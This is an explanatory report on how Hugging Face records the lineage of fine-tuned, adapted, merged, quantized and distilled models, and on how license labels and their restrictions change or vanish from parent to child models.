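# Lineage Records and License Drift in Fine-Tuned Derivatives of Open Models

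## Open models, their derivatives and their licenses

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download. These parameters, also called weights, are the numbers a neural network uses to turn an input into an output. Training sets their values, and a current language model has billions of them. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own hardware, without the developer's knowledge, and can also change it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that developers cannot recall weights once they have published them.

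Most people who publish models alter an existing one instead of training their own from scratch. They publish the result as a new model, usually on Hugging Face, a company whose website (the "Hub") is the largest public collection of models. The Open Source Initiative (OSI), a nonprofit that approves software licenses as open source, lists as its first finding in *State of the Source at ATO 2025* that most models build on existing ones. A derivative is a model made by altering or combining the weights of other models. Its parent is the model its maker started from, its base model is the first in the chain, and its lineage is the whole network of parents and children.

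The developer of a base model usually attaches a license that sets conditions on using and redistributing the model. As people pass the model on, both the conditions and the knowledge of where it came from can be lost.

### Four ways to make a derivative

Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* distinguishes four relations between a model and its parent, and the differences matter both for licensing and for tracing.

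A *fine-tune* is a model made by further training an existing model, called its parent. The developer loads the parent's weights, runs new examples through the network, measures how far the output is from the desired one and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. After many rounds, the developer saves a complete new set of weights, normally of the same size and layout as the parent's. The aim may be to make the model better at legal questions or Finnish, for example, or to strip out safety protections. *An Empirical Analysis of Machine Learning Model and Dataset Documentation* (Stalnaker, Wintersgill and colleagues, 2024) mentions specialization and the removal of safety protections together.

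An *adapter* is a small file of added weights that changes a parent model's behavior when the two are loaded together. The usual method is LoRA (low-rank adaptation). For a layer whose weights form a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix W, about 16.8 million numbers, LoRA leaves W unchanged and trains two thin matrices, U (4,096 by 8) and V (8 by 4,096). The layer then computes with W + UV. U and V together hold 65,536 numbers, 256 times fewer than W, so the adapter takes little compute to train and is easy to share. Because an adapter is useless without its parent, *Model Publishing & Model Cards* (2026), a set of course notes, treats the exact base model and revision as critical documentation. A developer can also add UV into W permanently and publish the sum as a full-size model. The course notes call the result a "merged model", although it has only one parent.

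On the Hugging Face Hub and in the rest of this report, a *merge* is a derivative of two or more models. The simplest recipe averages the models' weights position by position, which requires that they share an architecture and tends to work best when they also share an ancestor. Other recipes take some layers from one model and the rest from another. Because a merge has several parents, it may inherit several licenses. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) mapped 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. They point out that merges also don't fit a family tree in which every model has at most one parent, and they found merges to be much rarer than the other kinds of derivative.

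A *quantized copy* is the same model at lower numerical precision. A model with 30 billion weights takes up about 60 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and about 15 gigabytes at 4 bits, so the copy fits on a much cheaper machine, though its quality is slightly lower. Some developers make quantized copies of their own models. Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF* (2026), for instance, contains two quantized builds of a language model the company released in August 2026. Very often, though, a user with no connection to the developer makes the copy and publishes it under their own account.

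Derivatives can have derivatives. When Laufer and colleagues took their snapshot, the family tree of Granite 3.1, a language model from IBM, had 147 members across five generations. IBM's model had eighteen children, five of them fine-tunes and the rest quantized copies. Only two of the eighteen, both fine-tunes, had children of their own. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) attributes 7% of model downloads on Hugging Face to models at least two rounds of derivation away from their base.

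### License families

*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) defines a model license as a legal document that sets the terms of use and access between a model's provider and its user. Most licenses rely on copyright. The owner permits copying and adaptation that would otherwise infringe, on certain conditions. How far copyright protects model weights is unsettled, so many model licenses are also contracts that the user accepts by using the model. Five license families cover nearly everything on the Hub.

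*Permissive* licenses such as MIT and Apache-2.0 allow nearly any use, including commercial use. They typically require anyone who passes the work on to keep the copyright and license notices.

*Copyleft* licenses, of which the GPL is the best known, also require anyone who distributes a modified version to release it under the same license or a compatible one.

*Non-commercial* licenses, mostly the Creative Commons variants with "NC" in the name, allow sharing and often adaptation but forbid commercial use. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, classify them separately from copyleft licenses, whereas Laufer and colleagues describe CC BY-NC as copyleft. The two studies' totals for each license family are therefore not directly comparable.

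A Responsible AI License (*RAIL*) restricts what people can do with a work, which MIT and Apache-2.0 do not. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2024) traces the idea to 2018 and to this gap in the other licenses. CompVis' *CreativeML Open RAIL-M* (2022), written for the image generator Stable Diffusion, has an attachment that forbids, among other things, harassing people, giving medical advice and making fully automated decisions that harm someone's legal rights. Its typical obligation is the flow-down clause, which requires anyone who distributes the model or a derivative to include the same restrictions, as an enforceable provision, in whatever agreement governs the recipient's use.

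*Company licenses* are the terms a developer writes for its own models. Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024) requires distributors of derivatives to supply a copy of the agreement, display "Built with Llama" and begin the new model's name with "Llama". Any company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out must ask Meta for a separate license. Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025) has the same terms. Google's *Gemma Terms of Use* are closer to a RAIL and contain a flow-down clause worded almost the same as CompVis's.

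Some of these texts also define derivatives more broadly than the four types above. Both the CreativeML license and the Gemma terms cover a model trained on the original's outputs to imitate it (distillation), even if that model contains none of the original's weights.

An acceptable-use policy is a list of forbidden uses and differs from a license, though people often confuse the two. Google's list for Gemma, of which ScanCode LicenseDB keeps a copy, includes spam, phishing, malware, the unlicensed practice of law or medicine, and attempts to get around safety filters. The list binds users only because the Gemma terms incorporate it by reference, and Llama's licenses do the same with Llama's policy. Both policies are at web addresses separate from the license, so a person who copies only the license file passes on a reference to the restrictions rather than their text, unlike with CompVis's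 license, which contains the restrictions itself.

Google and Meta have since moved to a permissive license for new releases. Google announced Gemma 4 under Apache-2.0 in April 2026 (*Gemma 4*, 2026), and Meta did the same with Muse Glimmer in August, according to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026). The older terms still govern the earlier Gemma and Llama models and their very large number of derivatives.

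### The mix on Hugging Face

For the most recent count, *License Distribution on Hugging Face*, the analyst firm RedMonk scanned about 2.9 million models in the spring of 2026 and found that almost 70% had no license. Where copyright applies, a missing license gives users no permission, and an unlabeled derivative may still be subject to its parent's terms.

Among the nearly one million remaining models, Apache-2.0 was the most common license, with about two and a half times as many models as MIT, which came second. The OpenRAIL family came third. More than two thirds of licensed models had an OSI-approved license. RAILs have fallen from second place since January 2024, when McDuff and colleagues found them on 24.0% of licensed models, compared with 38.1% for Apache-2.0 and 17.5% for MIT.

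All of these figures are counts of labels, which uploaders choose themselves. RedMonk warns that some models labeled Apache are derived from Llama, and considers such labels ineffective because nobody can grant rights they do not have. The share of models free of use restrictions is therefore lower than the share with a permissive label, but these figures don't show by how much.

### Two meanings of "license drift"

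Researchers use the phrase *license drift* for two different things. Jewitt and colleagues use it for the process by which legal and ethical obligations disappear as datasets, models and applications build on one another. For example, a model's license may forbid commercial use while the license of an application built on it permits that use.

Laufer and colleagues define drift between two licenses as the more common direction of change from parent to child. For every pair of license labels, they count how often a parent has one and its child the other, in each order. If 90 children of Gemma-labeled parents have an Apache-2.0 label and 10 children of Apache-2.0-labeled parents have a Gemma label, the drift runs from Gemma to Apache-2.0. Drift in this sense can add obligations as well as remove them. In the ordering of licenses that best fits their data, Apache-2.0 comes before GPL-3.0, and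 a child that moves from Apache-2.0 to GPL-3.0 takes on a duty its parent did not have.

In the reverse case, a developer might fine-tune a Llama model and keep the Llama label but leave out the copy of the agreement that Meta requires. Laufer's method would detect no change because the label is the same, even though the developer has dropped one of Meta's conditions. From here on, "license drift" means the loss of upstream obligations, and "direction of change" means the pattern that Laufer and colleagues measured.

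### Why a new label need not be a breach

A child model's license label can differ from its parent's without a violation, as Stalnaker and colleagues caution. In 36,441 of the 274,104 parent-child pairs they compared, both models had a license but shared none. The largest group of these, 11,001 pairs, went from CC BY-NC to Apache-2.0, which drops a ban on commercial use and so looks like a potential violation. The next largest, 7,427 pairs, went from Apache-2.0 to CC BY-NC. Developers may generally make that change, since Apache-2.0 lets people put their own terms on modified versions as long as they keep the notices.

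Other changes in label from parent to child may only be corrections. In 1,720 pairs, the parent was labeled "other" and the child "llama3", and Stalnaker and colleagues found elsewhere that some uploaders label Llama 3 models "other" even though Hugging Face has a label for them.

Even licenses with use restrictions can allow a derivative to carry a new license label. The CreativeML license lets the maker of a derivative offer it under "additional or different license terms", provided the maker passes on the use restrictions, and the Gemma terms contain a similar permission. A licensor may also waive restrictions for a particular licensee, according to The Turing Way's *Machine Learning Model Licenses*, and an owner can release its own model under other terms. Readers therefore cannot tell from an Apache-2.0 label alone whether a derivative's files repeat every restriction or its maker never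 read the parent's license. The legal effect of a permissive label on the restrictions is a separate question that depends on the exact wording of the parent's license.

License labels can also be ambiguous for merged models. Stalnaker and colleagues traced one popular quantized copy back to a merge of two models, one under Apache-2.0 and the other under CC BY-NC. The merge's maker listed both licenses, and the maker of the quantized copy repeated them. Presumably both sets of terms apply, but the Hub's metadata can't specify whether a model's listed licenses all apply or are alternatives. A downstream developer who reads the pair as a choice will pick Apache-2.0 and, in good faith, drop the ban on commercial use.

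### A chain of four models

An invented example puts these pieces together.

| Model | How it came about | License label |
|---|---|---|
| A | A company trains it from scratch | The company's own license, with use restrictions and a flow-down clause |
| B | A developer fine-tunes A | Apache-2.0 |
| C | A second developer merges B with an unrelated model, one that does not descend from A | Apache-2.0, copied from B |
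| D | A hobbyist makes a quantized copy of C | Apache-2.0, copied from C |

Only the developer of B dealt with A's license. The developers of C and D each copied the license label from the model they started with, and may not know that A's restrictions exist. A person who downloads D sees a small, free, permissively labeled model and perhaps the name of C. But D's weights still come partly from A, in altered and rounded form, and D may have inherited a flaw from A.

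What do the pages for B, C and D record about where each model came from and how its maker changed it? Which of A's restrictions, if any, bind someone who downloads D? If D does harm, or someone finds a flaw in A, can an investigator trace the lineage between them?

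## What a derivative's page on Hugging Face records

Every model on the Hub has a repository, a folder of files with a public page. The page displays the model card, a file named README.md. Hugging Face's guide to the format, *Model Cards*, describes two overlapping parts: text for people and, above it, a header of named fields for software. The Hub uses the header to filter models, display their licenses and link parents with children. Following the invented chain from model D back to model A therefore depends on what three different uploaders typed into their models' headers.

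### The fields and who fills them in

Uploaders can fill in the header by using a form on the model's page, editing the file or running a Python program. The fields for lineage and licensing are optional. Hugging Face tells uploaders that they "can" specify a base model, a license and datasets.

The `base_model` field holds the Hub name of the model's parent in the form account/repository, for example `HuggingFaceH4/zephyr-7b-beta`. For a merge, the uploader lists two or more names. The field's name is ambiguous for a long chain. D's maker started from C, but the chain's base model is A, so an uploader who takes the field name literally will enter A. The guide has no rule on which of the two to enter. The intended entry seems to be the direct parent, because Hugging Face's own example of a merge lists a model that, judging by its name, is already a fine-tune of Mistral 7B.

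A companion field, `base_model_relation`, takes one of four values: `finetune`, `adapter`, `merge` or `quantized`. If the uploader leaves it out, the Hub infers the relation using a rule that Hugging Face does not explain in the guide.

The Hub then turns these entries, which come only from the derivative's side, into tags. One quantized copy of MiniMax-M2.5, a Chinese language model, has two of them. One consists of `base_model:` and the parent's name, and the other also includes the word `quantized`. The Hub uses these tags to show a small family tree on a model's page, and users can search for everything that lists a given parent.

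The `license` field takes a standard identifier such as `apache-2.0`. If the license has no standard identifier, the uploader enters `other` and adds the license's name and a link to its text. There is no field for the parent's license, and the guide doesn't describe any comparison between it and the child's.

The `datasets` field lists training data by Hub name, and the page links to any dataset that is on the Hub. *Building a model card*, part of Hugging Face's course for developers, uses CamemBERT as its example. The card's header contains `fr`, `mit` and `oscar`, which the Hub uses to identify the model as a French model with an MIT license, trained on the OSCAR dataset.

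The only check Hugging Face mentions in the guide is that the form validates the entry in a model's task field. It describes no step in which anyone compares a derivative's weights with those of the parent it names, or confirms that the developer trained on the listed datasets.

Many libraries fill some of the gaps by adding metadata when a developer uploads a model, but they can only add the information they have. In January 2026 a user uploaded a model named `bert_base_retrained` to Hugging Face with a card generated by a training tool. A comment in the card advises the user to proofread and complete it, but the user had not even replaced the placeholder for their username. The tags include the architecture, BERT, but no parent or license. The name suggests that it descends from Google's BERT base model, but a search for BERT base's declared children would miss it.

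Other uploaders did not know about the field. A Hugging Face employee, julien-c, in *[metadata] Also specify base_model here to display in the hub UI*, asked a user named bartowski to add the parent's name to a quantized copy. Bartowski liked the result and replied that he would include the field from then on. Hugging Face advises developers to put quantized copies in a separate repository and link them through `base_model`. That repository has its own license field, which the uploader has to fill in again.

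### A header for model B

Model B, the fine-tune of A that its developer labeled Apache-2.0, might have this header:

```yaml
---
license: apache-2.0
base_model: company-a/model-a
base_model_relation: finetune
datasets:
- developer-b/support-chats
language:
- en
---
```

This header is better than most, and it puts B in A's family tree. But to see that the license label is a problem, a reader has to open A's page, find the company license there and compare it with B's label.

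The dataset entry is only a name. It doesn't show how many of the chats the developer used, whether the developer also used other data, or who wrote the chats. They could be conversations with real customers or the output of another AI model.

A developer can correctly use `finetune` after adjusting every weight over several weeks, or after training an adapter in an hour and permanently adding it to A's weights. The label also covers training in several stages, such as on sample answers and then on people's preferences between answers.

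The header has no field for changes to safety, so it would also fit a version of A that someone had trained to stop refusing dangerous requests.

B's developer could explain all of this in the text below the header. Hugging Face recommends that cards describe a model's training parameters, intended uses and limitations. But free text is hard to search across millions of models, and Laufer and colleagues found that a derivative's card tends to be shorter than its parent's.

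### Counting the derivatives

Hugging Face published its latest figures on November 30, 2026, in *State of Open Source on Hugging Face* (Reynolds, 2026). *Hugging Face报告*, from the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (ifeng, 2026), reports that the Hub had more than 3 million public models and that users had created about 2 million new repositories in the first ten months of the year, including datasets and hosted applications as well as models. That is roughly 6,600 a day, too many to check by hand. In September, AI agents created about one in seven new repositories.

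The report puts the number of derivatives of Qwen, Alibaba's model family, at more than 170,000. The most recent figures for the other large families come from Hugging Face's previous report, from August, which Constellation Research quotes. That report counted 151,448 derivatives for Qwen and 82,506 for Google. Qwen had 2.6 times as many as Meta and 4.7 times as many as Llama alone, which implies about 58,000 for Meta, including about 32,000 for Llama. Qwen was gaining 180 to 210 derivatives a day, a rate that accounts for the rise to 170,000 by late November.

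Alibaba claimed more than 300,000 Qwen derivatives, about twice Hugging Face's count, in an emailed statement that Fortune (2026) reported in August. TNW's *Qwen is the world’s most downloaded open model* gives both figures and notes that the Hub's download statistics exclude models distributed elsewhere, and that Alibaba runs its own platform, ModelScope. Hugging Face's count of derivatives presumably has the same limit, which may explain part of the gap. Some of the rest may be Qwen fine-tunes whose makers left `base_model` blank, since Hugging Face probably doesn't count them.

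It is hard to establish how many such models exist, because an empty field can mean either that a model is original or that its maker didn't name the parent. In an old, undated snapshot on librarian-bots' *Base model explorer*, a search tool on the Hub, 334,360 of about 889,000 models (37.6%) had base-model information. Wei, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community*, retrieved 2,556,240 model records on February 3, 2026 and found usable links for 750,495 (29%). In both cases, the number of derivatives among the remaining models is unknown.

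No single field gave Wei and colleagues all the links they found. They started with the `base_model:` tags and, for models without one, searched three other fields in order. Two of these come from the card, and the other comes from the configuration file that PEFT, a software library for training adapters, saves alongside an adapter. That file contains the "name or path" of the parent, so an adapter with an empty card may still have a parent on record. But if the entry is a path to a folder on the developer's own computer, it may not identify the parent to anyone else.

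They then removed empty values, models listed as their own parent, and links whose type they could not determine. The final network has 685,139 models, at least 65,000 fewer than they had found links for. It includes 270,177 adapters, 243,502 fine-tunes, 124,908 quantized copies and 14,455 merges.

Even a complete entry can describe a model poorly. Wei and colleagues define a merge as a combination of weights without additional training. One of their examples is Nvidia's Eagle2.5-8B, whose parents include an image model and a Qwen language model. But Nvidia trained the combined system extensively after joining such components, and the label `merge` omits that training.

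Skipped generations are harder to notice, and the index for which Wei and colleagues built the network shows how much they can matter. The index measures whether developers build on a new model or keep returning to its parents. Among models published in the 90 days after the new one, X is the number that derive from it but not from its parents, Z the number that derive from its parents but not from it, and Y the number that derive from both. Apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the index is

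(X − Z) / (X + Y + Z).

In the worked example, X is 3, Y is 1 and Z is 2, so the index is 1/6, a slight shift toward the new model. If one of the three developers counted in X had entered the new model's parent in `base_model` instead of the new model itself, X would be 2 and Z would be 3. The index would then be −1/6, reversing the result. The same mistake would hamper a search for a flaw that B's developer introduced, because any child of B whose developer had entered A would be missing from the list of B's descendants.

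### An audit of the 500 most-downloaded models

The most popular models on Hugging Face are far more likely to have an explicit license than models on the Hub as a whole. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the 500 models with the most downloads on January 11, 2026, and found that 498 (99.6%) had a model card and 425 (85.0%) had an explicit license. In RedMonk's scan of the whole Hub, only about 30% of models had a license.

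Chae and colleagues also report safety-specific fields for 376 models (75.2%). They analyzed safety content by searching the cards for keywords from a list of AI risks by NIST, the US standards agency. Words related to information security appeared in 288 cards, to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear dangers in 256, and to harmful bias in 183. A card can mention a risk without anyone having tested the model for it, so neither these counts nor the 75.2% figure shows how many models were tested. Chae and colleagues also complain that many safety sections consist of general disclaimers and don't describe the tests or the conditions under which the safeguards fail.

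Only 106 models (21.2%) had an acceptable-use policy. Chae and colleagues did not count the usage policy Alibaba has published for Qwen, because neither the model cards nor the licenses refer to it. Qwen made up 19.2% of the sample, so counting the policy would raise the share to about 40%. Leaving it out seems right when the question is what a page records, since someone who reads only a Qwen model's page and license would not learn that the policy exists.

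Chae and colleagues found that popularity did not predict documentation among the 500 models. Downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in the number of governance keywords in a model's card. The developer mattered more, as cards from Meta and Google contained many of the keywords and Qwen's contained few.

But all 500 are unusually popular. The Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 (Wallstreetcn), in *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, reports from Hugging Face's August figures that 85.6% of models had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, while 1.5% of repositories accounted for 99.2% of all downloads. The audit therefore covers much of what people use, but almost none of the small fine-tunes and copies that make up most of a family tree. Even among American models with more than 20 billion parameters from the first seven months of 2026, 30% had no clearly stated license.

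### Distillation and "hidden heritage"

All four relation types describe what happened to a parent's weights. A model can also learn its behavior from another model without using its weights. In distillation, a developer prompts one model (the teacher) and trains another (the student) to produce similar answers. In a related method, the teacher only picks the better of two answers, and the developer trains the student to produce answers like the ones picked.

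Chae and colleagues call the result a "hidden heritage" problem. Developers rarely disclose such influences in any standard way, so people who build on the student can't tell whether its refusal behavior, or the values behind its answers, come from its own developer or from the teacher. They also can't judge how much errors in the teacher's output have contaminated the student's training data.

DeepSeek's distilled models show why one field is not enough. The Chinese company trained existing Llama and Qwen models on answers from its own, much larger model R1. Each distilled model has a parent that supplied its weights and a teacher that supplied its style of reasoning. The `base_model` field and the value `finetune` suit the parent, but no value suits the teacher. Chae and colleagues note that the distilled models fall under both the MIT license and the original parent's license. This further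 complicates the header, which may have only one license entry.

The `datasets` field can fill part of the gap if the developer publishes the teacher's answers as a dataset and names the teacher on the dataset's page. A reader then has to go from the model's page to the dataset's page to find the teacher. If the developer keeps the data private, the reader won't find it at all.

The gap affects licensing as well as tracing. The CreativeML license and the Gemma terms count such students as derivatives, so a student may carry obligations from its teacher's license even though its page has no field for the teacher. If someone finds that a teacher gives dangerously wrong medical advice, the teacher's developer can search the Hub for declared fine-tunes and quantized copies but has no equivalent list of students. Comparing weights would not reveal the link, because the student has none of the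 teacher's weights. Chae and colleagues propose a new card with entries for teachers, synthetic data and AI feedback.

### When the parent changes or disappears

The `base_model` field holds the name of a repository, and that repository's owner can change what the name refers to. Hugging Face's guide to model cards does not cover what happens to a derivative's record when its parent is deleted, renamed or gated, but much of this can be inferred from the field's design.

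If a parent's owner deletes the repository, the child's header still contains the parent's name, but the name no longer links to anything. The parent's card is deleted too, along with its license and the name of the grandparent. If B's developer deleted B, C's header would still contain B's name, but nothing on the Hub would connect B to A. An investigator who started from D could trace the lineage only as far as the missing B, and might never learn that A's license was relevant.

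Renaming a parent model does less damage because the Hub normally redirects the old address to the new one. A researcher who matches names as text may still count one parent as two.

Users can download a gated model's files only after accepting terms or getting the owner's approval, as with Meta's Llama models. The model's name and usually its card remain visible, but an outsider who wants to check a claimed relationship by comparing weights must first get access to the parent.

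An owner can also replace a model's weights and keep its name, and the `base_model` field has no place for the parent's exact revision. If A's developer fixed a flaw by uploading new weights to the same repository, B's header would not show whether B came from the flawed version or the repaired one. Developers who publish a repaired model in a new repository can link to it from the old page with the `new_version` field, but a user of B would see that link only by visiting A's page.

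Intermediaries make these problems more likely. Unsloth, a community account that republishes other developers' models in quantized and ready-to-train form, was the third-largest source of derivatives after Qwen and Google in Hugging Face's August count, as quoted by Constellation Research. A developer who starts from one of Unsloth's copies of Qwen will naturally enter that copy as the parent. The recorded path back to Alibaba then runs through a repository that Alibaba doesn't control, and if Unsloth removed it, every model made from that copy would lose its recorded link to Qwen.

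## How licenses change from parent to child across 1.86 million models

In August 2025, Laufer and colleagues published a count of how often a child model's license label differs from its parent's. Anyone with a copy of every header on the Hub can make such a count. They downloaded the metadata of all 1.86 million public models, in lists of at most 1,000, and then requested the model cards one at a time. They linked each model to any parent named in its tags and did not try to infer undeclared parents.

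They call a difference between parent and child a "mutation". Their general formula also covers traits such as language, where a model can have several values:

mutation = 1 − (values that both models have) / (values that either model has)

The study assumes each model has one license label, so a parent-child pair scores 0 if the labels match and 1 if they differ. The average over all pairs is the share of children whose label differs from the parent's.

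The license changed in 14.98% of Laufer's 320,065 parent-child pairs, or about 48,000. Counts from Stalnaker and colleagues give a similar rate of 13.3%. Laufer's pairs must include more than fine-tunes, because the dataset has only 191,072 fine-tuning links, but the paper doesn't give separate rates for each kind of derivative. Duan, Du and colleagues (2025) report that adapters and quantized copies together make up 43% of the declared links on the Hub. Someone who only compresses a model has little reason to pick a new license, so the rate for fine-tunes alone could be higher than 15%.

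### Putting 20 licenses in order

Laufer and colleagues then asked whether the license changes run in a consistent direction. Suppose there were only three licenses and 200 changes between them.

| Pair of licenses | First to second | Second to first |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma and MIT | 30 | 5 |
| Gemma and Apache-2.0 | 90 | 10 |
| MIT and Apache-2.0 | 40 | 25 |

Most changes in each row go in one direction: Gemma to MIT, Gemma to Apache-2.0, and MIT to Apache-2.0. Of the six possible orderings of these licenses, the best is the one that agrees with the most majority directions. Here that is Gemma, MIT, Apache-2.0, which agrees with all three. It matches only 160 of the 200 individual changes (80%), because the other 40 went against the majority in their row. An ordering's fit can therefore be measured by the share of majority directions it matches or by the share of individual changes.

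A perfect ordering doesn't always exist. If the 90 and the 10 were swapped, the directions would form a loop from Gemma to MIT to Apache-2.0 and back to Gemma, and every ordering would contradict at least one of them. But a perfect ordering of only three licenses means little. If coin flips set the three directions, six of the eight possible outcomes would allow one.

With 20 licenses, a good fit is much harder to get by luck. Laufer and colleagues found a direction for 140 of the 190 possible pairs. Their best ordering agrees with 132 of those 140 directions (94.29%) and with 84.26% of the individual changes. They write that random changes would allow a fit of only about half. That estimate is too low, since the best of a huge number of orderings will beat half by luck. Their conclusion still holds, because if coin flips had set all 140 directions, the chance that any ordering would agree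 with 132 or more is below one in 100 billion.

Gemma is furthest upstream, followed by Llama 3.1 and 3.2, two RAILs (OpenRAIL++ and CreativeML OpenRAIL-M), CC BY-NC 4.0, Llama 3 and Llama 2. MIT is ninth, followed by AFL-3.0, BigScience's BLOOM RAIL and Llama 3.3. Apache-2.0 is thirteenth. The last seven are CC BY-NC-SA 4.0, CC BY 4.0, the plain OpenRAIL label, Artistic-2.0, CC BY-SA 4.0, GPL-3.0 and, furthest downstream, CC.

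The first eight licenses all limit what people may do with a model. When a child of a Gemma-labeled parent has a different label, it is most often Apache-2.0 or MIT, neither of which contains Gemma's requirement to pass the agreement on. Laufer and colleagues describe the pattern as a drift from restrictive and commercial licenses toward permissive and copyleft ones.

That is broadly right, but a license's position in the list is a poor guide to how strict it is. Llama 3.3 and BLOOM RAIL come after MIT. CC BY-NC-SA, which forbids commercial use, comes after Apache-2.0. The plain OpenRAIL label also comes after Apache-2.0, in sixteenth place, and the paper leaves it out of its tally of the last eight licenses.

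The direction between two licenses can also reflect a fairly even split. In the pairs that Stalnaker and colleagues compared, most changes between CC BY-NC and Apache-2.0 were to Apache-2.0, as in Laufer's ordering, but 40% went the other way. Since 50 pairs of licenses have no direction, some of the rarer labels could probably move a few places in the ordering without worsening the fit.

### A partial replication from 2026

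No 2026 study appears to have recomputed the ordering on newer data. Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026) come closest in *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting*, which uses a snapshot from January 2025. They took 64,669 pairs of language models with declared licenses, followed each lineage from its first model to its last, and collapsed repeats, so that Apache-2.0, Apache-2.0, MIT becomes Apache-2.0, MIT.

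More than 92% of the resulting 60,965 chains had a single label throughout. That suggests fewer changes than Laufer found, where 15% of pairs changed, even though a chain can contain several pairs and so has more chances to change. The selection of models may explain part of the gap, because Ajibode and colleagues left out every model without a task label or a configuration file, about half of those available.

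The most common change was from MIT to Apache-2.0, which occurred in 1.39% of chains, while the reverse occurred in 0.40%. The change from MIT to Apache-2.0 matches Laufer's ordering but removes no use restriction. The change from CC BY-NC to Apache-2.0, which drops a ban on commercial use, occurred in 0.31% of chains.

Ajibode and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict missing licenses using configuration files and tags. Once they added its predictions, changes from Apache-2.0 to MIT became more common than changes from MIT to Apache-2.0 (1.08% against 0.80%). The classifier was right about only 74% of licenses in a test, so its errors may have caused the reversal. Still, the pattern among labeled models may not hold for the many unlabeled ones.

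Ajibode and colleagues found that 34.8% of license patterns are incompatible, but this figure doesn't measure the same thing as Laufer's 15%. It is the share of distinct license sequences that contain a conflict (87 of 250), so a sequence that occurs once counts as much as the all-Apache sequence, which covers 38,216 models. The 87 also include moves from permissive to strong copyleft licenses, which they themselves describe as compatible.

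### From changed labels to broken terms

In the abstract of their conference paper, Laufer and colleagues write that licenses drift "often in violation" of the upstream terms. In the longer version, they write only that a change might be a violation. The evidence supports the weaker wording, because they don't report checking whether the child models' files pass on the parent's restrictions, and some relabeling is lawful.

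Some changes are also artifacts of timing, because the study compares labels as they stood on the day of the download, which may differ from what the child's maker saw. On one model's discussion page, vquilonr, in *How this can be Apache-2.0 if it used Emilia as dataset*, asked how the model could have an Apache-2.0 license given the terms of its training data. The publisher changed the label to CC BY-NC. If anyone had already made a derivative and copied the Apache-2.0 label, comparing the two labels now would wrongly suggest that the derivative's maker had dropped a ban on commercial use.

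Others are errors with little at stake. In *Correct license tag to MIT to match TRELLIS upstream*, zeekay pointed out that a repackaged copy of Microsoft's TRELLIS was labeled Apache-2.0, while the original is under MIT. The wrong label may breach MIT's requirement to keep its notice, but it doesn't remove any use restrictions, because MIT has none.

The study probably misses breaches as well. It covers only declared parents, so at most 17% of the Hub's models can appear in it as children. An uploader can also remove a model's link to its parent with one edit. In *Update README.md*, ar08 changed a model's license from Apache-2.0 to MIT and deleted the line that named its parent, a TinyLlama copy. Without that line, a study like Laufer's could not count the new license as a change.

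The count presumably also misses models that drop their parent's license label altogether. If someone fine-tunes a Gemma model and leaves the license field blank, there is no second label to compare. This group could be large, since almost 70% of models in RedMonk's scan had no license.

The rate also counts a change only once, however many descendants it affects. In the invented chain from A to D, B's developer replaced A's license with Apache-2.0, and the developers of C and D copied the new label. The license changed in only one of the three parent-child pairs, a rate of 33%, but all three derivatives lack A's label. In Laufer's fine-tuning trees, 40,922 models (about 21% of the fine-tunes) had a grandparent, so an early change can spread to many models without raising the rate.

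For these reasons, the share of derivatives that break their parent's terms could be higher or lower than 14.98%. Estimating it would require someone to read the files and both licenses for a sample of parent-child pairs with changed and unchanged licenses.

### Shorter and more automatic model cards

Laufer and colleagues also found that about a third of all models on the Hub had no model card, but nearly every model in a family tree had one. Where parent and child both had a card, the child's was on average about 5,000 characters shorter, or roughly half as long.

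This is an average over pairs, so a well-documented model with 500 children counts 500 times. Part of the drop therefore probably reflects the documentation gap between large developers, whose models attract the most derivatives, and everyone else. The average doesn't show that model cards shrink by half with each generation.

About 30% of derivatives had cards with the phrase "automatically generated" or "generated automatically". Laufer and colleagues found these phrases in fine-tunes and adapters but not in merges or quantized copies, which suggests that they come from the software libraries people use for training. Such cards may record lineage as well as handwritten ones, since a training program can record which model it loaded, but the program has no comparable way to determine which license the uploader is entitled to use.

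### Preference, carelessness or a default setting

Laufer and colleagues suggest that so many labels move away from the parent's restrictions because market and behavioral pressures toward openness outweigh the threat of enforcement. A permissive label makes a model more attractive to companies, so some developers may well take the risk knowingly. But this explanation assumes that developers noticed the parent's license and chose their own label, and in some cases a tool seems to have set the label for them.

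hyu1, in *model2*, published a fine-tune of Llama 3.2 with a card from Unsloth's training software. The card gives the license as Apache-2.0, although Meta released Llama 3.2 under its own license. deveg, in *day1-train-model*, used the same software to fine-tune a small Qwen2.5 model that really is under Apache-2.0. The two cards have almost the same text and the same license line, so the line probably comes from a template. Both name the parent correctly, which means that a study of declared parents would include the Llama fine-tune and count its label as a change.

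Both cards also list English as the only language. Laufer and colleagues found a strong drift toward English labels too, and attribute it to demand for English-language products. A template like this one would produce some of both drifts. They also found that models with the same parent have metadata more similar to each other's than to the parent's. They read this as a sign of common pressures on developers, but common software such as this template could also contribute, because it would have the same effect.

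The Hub sometimes rejected the correct license. In a forum thread, *Llama 3.1 licence not allowed in hub upload?*, a user described entering `llama3.1` as the license and getting an error because it was not on the list of accepted values, which included Apache-2.0 and MIT. The Hub later accepted the Llama 3.1 label, but anyone who had chosen a permissive license to get past the error would have added to the drift.

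Other uploaders hadn't thought about the license field. In *Add License Tag*, robinsmits asked Unsloth to fill in a missing license because its absence seemed to be blocking submissions to a leaderboard. The reply was "Whoops!! Added Apache :)". Apache-2.0 may have been correct for that model, but the exchange doesn't suggest much deliberation.

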